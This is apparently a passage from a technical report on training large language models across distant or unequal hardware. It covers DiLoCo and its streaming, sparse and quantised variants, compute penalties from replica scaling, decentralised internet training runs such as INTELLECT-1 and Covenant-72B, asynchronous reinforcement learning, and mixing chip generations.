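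They also tried values of H from 50 to 2,000. Going from 50 to 1,000 cut communication to a twentieth and raised perplexity by 2.9%, or loss by about 1%. The method also tolerated missed exchanges. When each replica had a 50% chance of failing to send its outer gradient, final perplexity rose by only 2.1%. The algorithm was still designed for replicas that all work at the same speed. Later variants, including the one in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), try to relax this requirement.

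### Spreading out and shrinking the exchange

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, the number of bits sent over the whole run, by a factor of H. It does not reduce peak traffic, because the replicas still send the entire model at once when they synchronise. A link may therefore sit unused for ten minutes and then keep thousands of chips waiting while the replicas synchronise.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to fix this.

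The first is to synchronise the model in fragments of three layers each. Each fragment still waits H steps between exchanges, but the fragments take turns. With two fragments and H = 100, the first might synchronise at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. The total amount of data sent stays the same, but the peak is lower. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so each burst is an eighth of the size of a full synchronisation.

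The second change lets the replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit. If a fragment takes five steps to arrive, each replica meanwhile trains its own version. It then applies the outer step to the older shared version and blends the result with its own, typically half and half. This overlap gives each burst longer to arrive, so a slower link is enough, but it does not reduce the number of bits sent per burst or over the run. In tests on a model with 500 million parameters, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of no more than five steps, since longer delays bring little gain in speed.

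The third change is quantisation, which means storing numbers with fewer bits. The replicas send outer gradients as 4-bit numbers, each consisting of a sign and a power of two. This reduces both total and peak traffic. The receiving side adds the gradients up in 32 bits so that rounding errors do not build up in the sum. Quantisation did not measurably affect quality in the paper's tests.

The table shows how each change affects the bandwidth needed for the chips to spend 95% of their time computing. The figures come from the paper's simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model with H = 100 and 4.9 seconds of computation per step.

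| Method | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism, synchronised at every step | 391 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo | 49 Gbit/s |
| With fragments | 11 Gbit/s |
| With fragments and overlap | 5.2 Gbit/s |
| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit exchange | 1.1 Gbit/s |

DiLoCo alone sends a hundredth as much data as ordinary data parallelism but still needs an eighth of the bandwidth. Ordinary data parallelism can send gradients while the backward pass continues, but DiLoCo's chips stop computing during the exchange, so the exchange must fit into 5% of the running time. Sending the data in fragments and overlapping the exchange with computation recovers most of the lost bandwidth saving. The simulation covers only the links between sites and assumes that everything inside a site runs smoothly.

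The quality results come from real training runs, though of smaller models. With two replicas, a billion parameters and 250 billion tokens, Streaming DiLoCo and data parallelism both reached a loss of 2.45. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes, about 400 times as much as the 11 terabytes Streaming DiLoCo exchanged. At 4 billion parameters, the loss was 2.26 for Streaming DiLoCo and 2.25 for data parallelism.

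The three changes may not work as well separately. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested overlap without fragments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training diverged (the loss rose out of control) after about 900 steps with H = 100 and about 500 steps with H = 30. Besides easing the load on the network, fragments seem to help keep training stable, presumably because a late update then disturbs only a few layers at a time.

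All versions of DiLoCo need extra memory for the shared parameters and the outer momentum. Douillard and colleagues estimate that this adds 66% to the memory that data parallelism needs for the model and optimiser. Most of the extra memory can stay in a server's ordinary memory. If a 100-billion-parameter model is synchronised in fragments, it needs only about 20 gigabytes of the extra memory on the chips at any moment, an increase of 2%.

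### Sending only the largest changes

A replica can also leave out most of its outer gradient, which is called sparsification. The common top-k version sends only the k largest values and their positions. This reduces total and peak traffic, but simply discarding the other values loses information. Douillard and colleagues found that setting values to zero hurt quality much more than reducing their precision.

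Error feedback is the usual remedy. Each replica keeps a record of what it has not yet sent and adds it to the next outer gradient. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) combines this with DiLoCo's inner steps in a method called SparseLoCo. In each round, replica i does the following:

eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ

sent valuesᵢ = Q(top-k(eᵢ))

eᵢ ← eᵢ − sent valuesᵢ

Here eᵢ is the record, Q is quantisation, and β makes old leftovers fade slowly. If a parameter's change is too small to be sent in one round, it stays in the record. If later changes are in the same direction, the sum grows until the replica sends it. The record also stores rounding errors from quantisation. Because the record and the outer momentum both accumulate past outer gradients, the record partly replaces the momentum, and SparseLoCo drops the separate momentum term.

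Replicas must also send the position of each value they send, which reduces the savings. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained with SparseLoCo. In that training run, replicas picked the largest values separately within blocks of 4,096, so each position takes 12 bits. If a replica sent one value in 64 at 4 bits each, it would need 16 bits per value sent, including the position, compared with 256 bits to send all 64. The saving would be 16-fold instead of 64-fold.

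### The two-site example again

Synchronising the two sites at every six-second step, with 16-bit gradients, required at least 1.1 terabits per second. With H = 100 and 4-bit numbers, each site sends

405 × 10⁹ × 4 bits ≈ 1.6 terabits every 600 seconds,

which averages 2.7 gigabits per second. This is 400 times less, with a factor of 100 coming from the inner steps and 4 from the shorter numbers.

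A link sized for the average rate is enough only if the traffic is steady. If the chips stopped for each exchange and the developer accepted a 5% delay, the whole 1.6 terabits would have to cross in 30 seconds, which takes 54 gigabits per second. If Llama's 126 layers were instead sent three at a time, there would be 42 fragments of about 39 gigabits each, with one due about every 14 seconds. A link of 3 gigabits per second would deliver each fragment in 13 seconds, or just over two steps, well within the recommended limit of five. A 10-gigabit business connection would have capacity to spare.

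Infrequent synchronisation also reduces the bandwidth needed to train mixture-of-experts models. Douillard and colleagues simulated training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 35 billion for each token. To keep the chips fully busy, data parallelism needed about 1 terabit per second, while Streaming DiLoCo needed about 4 gigabits per second.

These figures show what the network could carry, not the quality of the resulting model. In the published comparisons of DiLoCo with data parallelism discussed here, the largest model has 10 billion parameters.

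### What fewer exchanges cost in compute

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the compute penalty. The Google team trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, both with data parallelism and with DiLoCo using 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas and an H of 30. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, so adding replicas divided the same amount of data among more of them. The team searched for the best learning rates and batch size for every combination, then used the results to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with up to four replicas.

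The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than data parallelism's. The last column converts the gap for eight replicas into a compute penalty. In the paper's data-parallel fit, loss is proportional to model size to the power of −0.0953. Compute grows with the square of model size, because the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Making up for a loss that is 1% too high therefore takes about 23% more compute.

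| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Compute penalty for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | 1.6 |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4 |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% | 1.3 |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | – |

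Adding replicas raises DiLoCo's loss relative to data parallelism, but the gap shrinks as models get larger. With two replicas, it disappears at around 2 billion parameters. DiLoCo can even reach a lower loss than data parallelism, because the outer step itself improves training. With a single replica, which saves no communication, DiLoCo still beat data parallelism at every model size.

The gap for four replicas has not clearly kept shrinking. It was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters and 0.29% at 10 billion. For 4 billion the paper gives 0.18%, but the losses it lists, 2.230 and 2.224, give 0.27%. Separate curves fitted to the smaller models predicted that four replicas would match data parallelism at about 4 billion parameters and do slightly better at 10 billion, but the actual run did slightly worse. Poor tuning could be the reason, because the larger runs used predicted settings instead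 of a full search. The fits are also too coarse to show whether the gap is still shrinking, since the data-parallel curve underestimates the loss at 10 billion parameters by about 3%, more than ten times the gap. By the same conversion, a gap of 0.29% would still mean using only about 6% more compute.

Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches than data parallelism does, and that the best batch size rises with the number of replicas. A developer can therefore finish training in fewer steps, which is useful when time is short.

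Their main results are for H = 30, but a slow link usually needs a larger H to save enough bandwidth. In additional tests with H up to 300, the loss rose with H, though less so in larger models. Douillard and colleagues tested Streaming DiLoCo at a billion parameters with four replicas, and the loss was 2.50 at H = 30 and 2.53 at H = 100, compared with 2.49 for data parallelism. The loss at H = 100 corresponds to a compute penalty of roughly 1.4, although they had not retuned the outer learning rate for four replicas. In a separate test with four replicas and H = 100, training the same model on more data narrowed the gap in loss from 0.06 after 25 billion tokens to 0.02 after 250 billion.

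### Why more replicas learn less from the same data

Charles and colleagues found that adding DiLoCo replicas makes a model worse when total compute and data are held fixed. In the 2023 DiLoCo experiments, perplexity improved from 15.18 with four replicas to 14.91 with sixteen, but each replica took the same number of steps in both runs, so the sixteen-replica run used four times as much compute and data.

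*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) finds the same reversal in a simplified mathematical model where both optimisers are plain SGD. Adding replicas always helps if the batch size per replica stays the same, but if the replicas share a fixed total batch, training is noisier with several replicas than with one at the same learning rates.

AdamW may make this worse. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) points out that DiLoCo's replicas never exchange the inner optimiser's running averages. Each replica estimates them from its own share of the batch, which shrinks as more replicas split it. MuLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo, uses Muon as the inner optimiser instead of AdamW.

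*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explores combining the replicas' results with methods developed for merging separately trained models, which try to stop the models' changes from cancelling out. It also describes the general pattern that, at equal compute, DiLoCo can beat data parallelism with a few replicas but gets worse as the number of replicas or inner steps increases.

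Choosing better moments to synchronise has so far brought a smaller gain. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the timing during training. In fine-tuning with eight workers, it needed 49 exchanges instead of DiLoCo's 65, which cut the data sent by about a quarter.

### From eight replicas to ten thousand

A large company might need a handful of replicas, one per site, while a project that gathers chips from the public might use thousands. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses results from Charles and colleagues to estimate how much extra compute such a project would need. On Epoch AI's interpretation of those results, going from one replica to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. The report "naively" extrapolates from this that 10,000 replicas would need six times as much compute as centralised training.

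The figure of six follows from assuming that every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the penalty by 1.5. In a formula, with M replicas:

compute penalty ≈ M^0.195

This gives 1.5 for M = 8 and 6.0 for M = 10,000. Each doubling of the replicas adds about 14% to the compute.

The data also support a higher estimate. Charles and colleagues fitted a single formula to all their DiLoCo runs, in which loss is proportional to N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116, where N is the number of parameters and M is the number of replicas. To cancel the effect of M, the developer has to enlarge the model and its data together, which takes M^0.24 times the compute, or 1.6 times for eight replicas and nearly 9 times for 10,000. Reading the measurements slightly differently therefore changes the answer by about half.

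Both formulas give the same penalty for every model size, which contradicts the measurements. The penalty for eight replicas fell from 2.2 at 35 million parameters to 1.25 at 2.4 billion. A frontier model is hundreds of times larger still, so a factor of 1.5 for eight replicas is probably too high for it, at least at H = 30. If the trend also holds for thousands of replicas, the figure of six is too high as well. Charles and colleagues found that other formulas predicted their held-out results more accurately than this one, and left the right form as an open problem.

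Evidence from higher replica counts suggests the opposite. *LACCO* (2026) trained a 134-million-parameter model with DiLoCo at H = 30 and a fixed total batch size.

| Replicas | Loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.941 |
| 4 | 2.961 |
| 8 | 3.029 |
| 16 | 3.143 |

Each doubling of the number of replicas raised the loss more than the one before. Going from 8 to 16 raised it by 3.8%, whereas both formulas would predict less than 1%. The model was tiny, and the other settings stayed the same even though the best learning rates and batch size change with the number of replicas. Better tuning would probably reduce the increase, but the result gives little reason to expect the penalty to grow as slowly above eight replicas as it does below. Overlap can raise the loss further. At 16 replicas, an overlapping variant called Eager DiLoCo reached a loss of 3.445, while LACCO's overlapping method came within 1%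 of ordinary DiLoCo.

The largest of the 2023 experiments used 64 replicas. It took eight times the compute of the eight-replica run but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. By Epoch AI's rule, about two-thirds of the extra compute should have been useful. The small improvement is weak evidence about large models, because the 64 replicas together processed about 2 trillion tokens, and a 150-million-parameter model would gain little from so much extra data under any training method.

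A run with 10,000 replicas would also need a much larger batch. Splitting Llama's batch of 16 million tokens among them would give each replica 1,600 tokens per inner step, less than one of the 2,048-token sequences that Charles and colleagues used. In their fit, the best batch size grows as M^0.34, or about 23-fold for 10,000 replicas, but that is 1,250 times the largest number of replicas used to measure the curve, which was eight. The estimate of six has the same weakness, though it is a reasonable placeholder. The real penalty could be well below six for a very large model, or several times higher if the steep rise at 16 replicas continues.

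The penalty matters even with a modest number of replicas if the developer could buy more fibre instead. Synchronising the 23 sites of Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design at every step adds at most five days to a 100-day run. With one DiLoCo replica per site, Epoch AI's rule for the penalty implies that the run would take about 1.8 times as long on the same chips, or about 84 extra days. Even if the true penalty at that scale were a tenth as large, it would add eight days. A company that can afford 10 gigawatts of chips therefore has good reason to pay for the fibre. Infrequent synchronisation is most valuable to developers who cannot get fast links at a price they can afford.

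## Runs over ordinary internet links

Projects that train over the ordinary internet have tested infrequent synchronisation under the hardest conditions. Their servers belong to many owners, exchange data at around a thousandth of data-centre speed and sometimes drop out during a run. Some projects also accept work from strangers, who may be careless or dishonest.

### Two pretraining runs

The start-up Prime Intellect pretrained INTELLECT-1 in late 2024. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) credits 30 companies and individuals with providing the servers, which had eight H100s each. The run took 42 days, starting with four servers and never using more than 14 at once, spread over North America, Europe and Asia.

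Covenant-72B, from the start-up Covenant AI and the research institute Mila, followed in March 2026. Anyone with a powerful enough server could join without approval, and a system on the Bittensor blockchain rewarded useful work. At least 70 participants contributed.

In both runs, each participant trained a full replica and synchronised it with a method based on DiLoCo.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
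|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Replicas at once | Up to 14 | Up to 20, on average 16.9 |
| Chips per replica | 8 H100s | 8 or more B200s |
| Inner steps between exchanges | 100 | 30 |
| Training time between exchanges | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time per exchange | 7.8 minutes (median across three continents) | 70 seconds |
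| Share of time spent training | 83% | 94.5% |

INTELLECT-1 synchronised every 100 steps and sent 8-bit values instead of 32-bit ones, which cut its traffic 400-fold. The median exchange took 103 seconds among servers in the United States, 382 seconds once Europe joined and 469 seconds with Asia as well. Light covers those distances in a fraction of a second, so slow connections caused nearly all of the delay. The servers exchanged data in a ring, so the slowest link slowed the whole exchange. Prime Intellect kept measuring the links and reordering the ring to avoid the worst ones. It also found that its encrypted private network had become a bottleneck between continents.

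Covenant-72B compressed its updates much more. Replicas sent only one value in 64, rounded to 2 bits, along with its position. This made each update 146 times smaller, about 16 gigabits instead of 2.3 terabits.

*Covenant-72B* reports that exchanges took 70 seconds with each server limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because at those speeds uploading a 16-gigabit update takes almost two and a half minutes and downloading the updates of 19 other replicas takes ten. The times would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes, which are eight times larger. The run would then have needed about 1 gigabit per second for uploads and 4 for downloads, which is ordinary for a small data centre but not for a home.

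The run is also harder to enlarge when every replica downloads every update. With 20 replicas, each downloads about 300 gigabits per exchange, and with 1,000, each would download 16 terabits. A ring all-reduce avoids this growth.

The last row of the table measures time, not how efficiently the chips ran during training. INTELLECT-1's chips achieved 43% of their peak FLOP/s without communication and 36% when training across three continents, not far below the 38 to 43% Meta achieved for Llama 3.1. Covenant-72B's batch size and 20-minute training window imply at most 24%, even excluding the time spent on exchanges. The fixed window may partly explain this, since servers that finished early had to wait.

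Both projects also had to handle servers joining and leaving during training. When a server joined INTELLECT-1, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model, which was tolerable because new servers arrived only every few days. Losing one server did little harm, but when four of twelve left at once, the team went back to a saved checkpoint. Covenant-72B kept about 24 participants active for its 20 places so that a replacement was usually ready. Participation still fell short of the plan, and the team had to stretch its learning-rate schedule mid-run.

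Because anyone could take part, the system needed defences against bad work. A validator applied a sample of the submitted updates to the model and measured whether each one lowered the loss. An honest participant's update should help most on the text assigned to that participant, so the validator penalised updates that helped more on other text, which suggested copying. The system also rescaled updates by their typical size so no single participant could dominate the average.

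### How good the models are

Neither team repeated its training run in a single cluster with the same model and data, so the available comparisons are with models that differ in data, age and compute.

INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's first LLaMA, from early 2023, were also trained on a trillion tokens and scored 35.1% and 46.9%. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, INTELLECT-1 scored 72%, below both LLaMA models and several other 7-billion-parameter models. Epoch AI's comparison is more favourable. It estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable overall as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period that took about as much compute to train.

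Covenant-72B came closer to its centralised counterparts. K2 is an open model from the LLM360 project. The compute figures use the 6ND rule, and the scores are percentages.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
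| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came from the last 14 billion tokens of training, about 1% of the total, when the team switched to a richer mixture with instructions, code and mathematics. Before that, it scored 62.5%, below both other models. It also benefited from more recent training data than Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Differences like these could easily mask a compute penalty of 1.3 or 1.5.

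Such runs do not always succeed. Nous Research, another start-up, trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens, using nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. The checkpoint that Covenant AI tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

### Sharing one model among small machines

Training with full replicas excludes anyone whose machine cannot hold the whole model. At ten bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model and its optimiser take more than 700 gigabytes, which is more than eight H100s can hold. In *Orion-100B*, an account of a test by the company Macrocosmos, Cruz puts the rent for an eight-B200 server at about $50 an hour and argues that almost nobody can afford to join a network at that price.

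Pipeline parallelism reduces the memory each machine needs, because each holds only a few layers. SWARM, a method published in 2023, adapts it to unreliable machines. Several machines hold copies of each stage, or group of layers. After processing a microbatch, a machine sends the activations to any available machine that holds the next stage. If a machine drops out, others with the same stage take over its work, and faster machines can be given more work. Machines that hold the same stage must also combine their updates from time to time, as replicas do.

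This sounds hopeless over the internet, since activations have to cross a link for every microbatch and at every stage boundary. But larger models suffer less from it. Between layers, a list of d numbers represents each token, where d is the model's width. The traffic per token therefore grows with d, while a layer's matrix multiplications grow with d²:

computing time ÷ sending time ∝ d² ÷ d = d

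When a model's layers are split across machines, doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic between machines and quadruples the arithmetic. With the same chips and links, computing time therefore doubles relative to transfer time, so machines can do more of the transfer while they compute. The SWARM paper calls this the square-cube law. Machines that each hold a full copy of the model don't get this advantage, because their arithmetic and the updates they exchange both grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

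Even so, activations need heavy compression. *What is Agora?*, by the start-up Pluralis, describes the company's system, which restricts the activations at each stage boundary to a small set of directions. A machine can then send coordinates along those directions instead of all d numbers, which cuts this traffic 100-fold. The model has to learn under that restriction, so the compression is part of its design.

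Macrocosmos used a similar technique to split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages. Each stage ran on three A100s, and the 48 chips were spread across five data centres in the United States. Compression cut each transfer from 141 to 2.2 megabytes, which reduced the transfer time from 1.3 seconds to about 0.02 at the median upload speed of 856 megabits per second. Cruz reports that the chips reached 31% of their peak FLOP/s while training, about 65% of the speed of a comparable cluster. Pauses to combine updates took up another 18% of the time.

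Those are good figures for such slow links, but Macrocosmos chose and rented all the machines and stopped after two days to save money. By then the model had been trained on 1.1 billion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. At the reported 9,000 tokens per second, training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take seven years.

Pluralis has trained smaller models for longer. In September 2025, it used more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model, though on only 37 billion tokens. Its largest run by compute, in May 2026, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 532 billion tokens, using about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. A 13-billion-parameter run in September 2026 was a systems test on 62 billion tokens.

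Volunteers supplied little of the computing power in the 8-billion-parameter run. A snapshot of the dashboard shows that Pluralis itself operated 92% of it. The swarm's total peak speed equalled that of about 29 H100s, so the volunteers supplied the equivalent of just over two H100s. The chips ran at 20.5% of their peak speed, roughly half the 40% that Pluralis gives for a similar model on a single server.

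### Why reinforcement learning splits more easily

After pretraining, developers often improve a model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts problems and learns from its scores. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of attempts at each problem. A program scores them, for example by checking the answer to a mathematics question, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts in each group more likely.

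In reinforcement learning, writing the attempts often takes more than 90% of the running time, according to Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*. The machines that write them download the model and send back text. They don't need one another's results, and they don't store gradients or optimiser state. A 32-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers is 64 gigabytes, which takes about nine minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second. An attempt of several thousand words is only tens of kilobytes.

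Machines would still sit idle if they had to wait for the newest parameters after every update. Asynchronous RL lets them keep working with a version typically two to five updates old while the next one downloads. Each update changes the model only slightly, so attempts made with the older version remain useful.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect applied this to QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model. More than 800 machines of different kinds generated attempts, while a small group of trusted servers computed all the updates. Relay servers passed on each new version of the model in pieces, so machines could start downloading before the whole file had arrived. Epoch AI reports that the contributors did about four times as much computation as the training servers. This was partly because Prime Intellect discarded any group whose attempts all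 earned the same score, since the model can't learn from comparing them, so the machines had to generate more attempts for every update.

Contributors could also cheat, for example by running a smaller model to save money. Jaghouar and colleagues had each machine record a short fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A validator could recompute these fingerprints from the finished text up to 100 times faster than the machine had written the text, because the validator could process all the tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. A fixed formula chose each machine's problems so that nobody could pick easy ones.

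INTELLECT-2 is stronger evidence that the infrastructure works than that the training improved the model. Prime Intellect says the model improved on QwQ-32B, but Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse. They leave open whether the cause was decentralised training or flaws common in RL research. Prime Intellect then trained a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting. That run is evidence that asynchronous RL works at a larger scale, but not that it works at that scale over the internet.

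Other training after pretraining has also been done over the internet. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* says that the company did all the post-training for this 36-billion-parameter model between data centres over the open internet. Hermes 4.3 and INTELLECT-2 both started from models that other companies had pretrained, so neither project had to supply the compute for pretraining.

### The distance to the frontier

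In a December 2025 forecast, Epoch AI calculated that the largest internet runs had grown 600,000-fold in compute since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. The largest internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the run behind xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close after five years or slightly longer. Epoch AI thought this unlikely before 2030.

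Bandwidth was not the main reason. Epoch AI estimated that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1 on the same links. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so this would mean 64 times the compute. Overlapping the exchanges with training could multiply that by four, for a total of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little under half of what Llama 3.1 405B took. The estimate assumes INTELLECT-1's links, which were much faster than a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

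Epoch AI doubted that these projects could gather enough chips. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and even the largest data centres held less than 2% of them, but a project has to persuade owners to contribute their chips. Epoch AI used two precedents to judge how many owners might agree.

The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins for medical research. It peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which over 100 days would give 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That total is generous because it counts every operation as useful training. Kryś and colleagues warn that the figure does not apply directly to AI, which is a very different workload.

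The second precedent is Bitcoin, whose participants earn money. Its network contains about $30 billion of equipment, which indicates how much investment such rewards can attract, although the machines themselves cannot train models. The same sum would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Prime Intellect's comparison with Bitcoin's electricity use, which is more than 10 gigawatts, is too favourable because AI equipment costs roughly ten times as much per watt.

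Epoch AI concluded from these precedents that internet networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times more compute. It expected this to leave room for three to six years of rapid growth. At a growth rate of 20-fold a year, though, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, and frontier models would keep using more compute in the meantime.

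The starting point is also probably too high. Epoch AI put the throughput of Covenant-72B's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 1/300 of a frontier data centre. The run's published settings imply about a tenth of that with all 20 places filled, and the 30-fold gap Epoch AI gives between the network and Folding@home fits the lower number. The network probably had less than 1/3,000 of a frontier data centre's throughput.

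Growth since the forecast looks slower than 20-fold a year. As of October 2026, Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed pretraining run over the internet. It used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came about 16 months later, so growth was roughly fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they don't suggest that the gap is closing. It may have widened since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, the gap is now several thousandfold.

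Claims of larger projects need checking. 0G, a blockchain company, contrasts Covenant-72B with its own 107-billion-parameter DiLoCoX, but describes DiLoCoX as a general training framework. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that Covenant AI had left Bittensor and that its former network planned a trillion-parameter model. As Orion-100B illustrates, a large parameter count would not by itself make it a large run.

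Even an open project can get more compute from one donation of GPU time than from a pool of contributors. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on GPU time donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and his wife. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and is due to finish training on 18 trillion tokens in December. The full run would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times as much as Covenant-72B's participants supplied in total.

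## Mixing chip generations in one run

Companies that buy AI chips in bulk every year or two own several generations at once. The older chips still do useful work, so owners keep them to recover their cost, as Tao, Silvestre and colleagues explain in *Tangram* (2026). Owners can easily give each generation a separate job, but combining them in one training run is harder because a synchronised run is only as fast as its slowest part.

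### Why unequal chips waste time

Suppose two groups have the same number of chips and each holds a full copy of the model, but the second group is half as fast. If each gets half of the batch, the fast group might finish in three seconds and the slow group in six. The fast group must wait for the slow group's gradient before it can update the model, so it idles half the time.

The slow group adds nothing in this arrangement, because the fast group could have processed the whole batch alone in six seconds. *Poseidon* (2026), a system for planning such runs, starts from the same problem.

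The usual remedy is to share the batch in proportion to speed. If the full batch has B tokens and group i processes sᵢ tokens per second, its share is

bᵢ = B × sᵢ ÷ (the sum of all groups' speeds).

The fast group now takes two-thirds of the batch and the slow group one-third, and both finish in four seconds. When the groups combine their gradients, they have to weight each gradient by its group's share of the batch. A plain average would count every token from the slow group twice as heavily as one from the fast group. With the right weights, the update is the same as on uniform chips, apart from rounding, so mixing chips doesn't require extra compute.

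Each replica's share of the batch cannot match its speed perfectly, because a developer can only assign whole sequences of text. Suppose a run like Llama's has 128 replicas and 2,048 sequences in each batch, and half of the replicas run at half speed. Ideally, each fast replica would get 21⅓ sequences and each slow one 10⅔. Rounding to 21 and 11 makes each step about 3% longer than the ideal. Larger batches reduce this loss.

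Reinforcement learning makes it harder to set each chip's share of the work, because nobody knows in advance how long each of the model's attempts will be. *HetRL* (2025) describes a system that estimates the shares for the phase when the model writes its attempts. In later phases, when the lengths are known, the system gives the longer attempts to the more powerful chips.

### What sharing the batch leaves unsolved

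Each group still has to hold a whole replica, which is difficult when chips differ in memory. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of chip, labelled A to D, on a model with 100 billion parameters. Chip D had the highest peak speed, more than 1.5 times that of an A100, but only 32 gigabytes of memory, so the team had to keep some data in the servers' ordinary memory. It processed 99.5 tokens per second. Chip A had a lower peak speed than an A100 but 96 gigabytes of memory, and it processed 136.9 tokens per second. A developer therefore has to measure each chip's speed on the actual model before dividing the batch.

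Older chips may lack the number formats that newer chips run fastest, which can cancel out the benefit of adding them. An A100, for example, lacks the 8-bit floating-point format that the H100 introduced. If a developer pairs each H100 with an A100 and runs both in 16 bits, each pair has a combined peak of 1,301 trillion FLOP/s, less than the 1,979 trillion the H100 could reach alone in 8 bits. Running each chip in its fastest format would raise the pair's peak to 2,291 trillion, only 16% more than the H100 alone, and the run would have to combine gradients that the two groups of chips had rounded differently. The mixed-chip systems discussed below rate their chips by 16-bit speed, so they provide little evidence on how well mixing formats works.

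Two kinds of chip can give slightly different answers even in the same number format, because they add long lists of numbers in different orders and round along the way. Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four chips and compared the loss at every step with an A100's. The average difference ranged from 0.4% for chip A to 1.2% for chip D, and the team accepted anything below 1.5%.

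That limit is loose, because a loss that stayed 1% too high would take about 23% more compute to correct, by the conversion used earlier for DiLoCo. However, the test counted differences in either direction, so the loss on chip D may not have been consistently worse. A run of 300 steps is also too short to show whether small errors build up.

Communication software causes more trouble when the chips come from different makers. NVIDIA's chips exchange data through NVIDIA's own library, which is incompatible with other makers' libraries. The simplest workaround is to copy the data to each server's main processor and send it over an ordinary network connection. Tang and colleagues wrote software that lets different chips exchange data directly, which cut the average delay to about a tenth. In a run on 1,408 chips, though, going back to the workaround made each whole training step only 10% longer.

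Chips of different generations from one maker usually avoid this problem because they share software. The difficulty is greatest in China, where many companies design their own AI chips. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has identified incompatibility between chips as a major obstacle to using computing power flexibly, according to Global Times (2026), a state newspaper.

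### Giving each chip layers to suit it

A developer can also connect different kinds of chips in a pipeline instead of placing a full replica on each kind. Each stage then uses only one kind of chip, and faster chips get more of the model's layers. In the example with two groups, the fast group would take 84 of Llama's 126 layers and the slow group 42.

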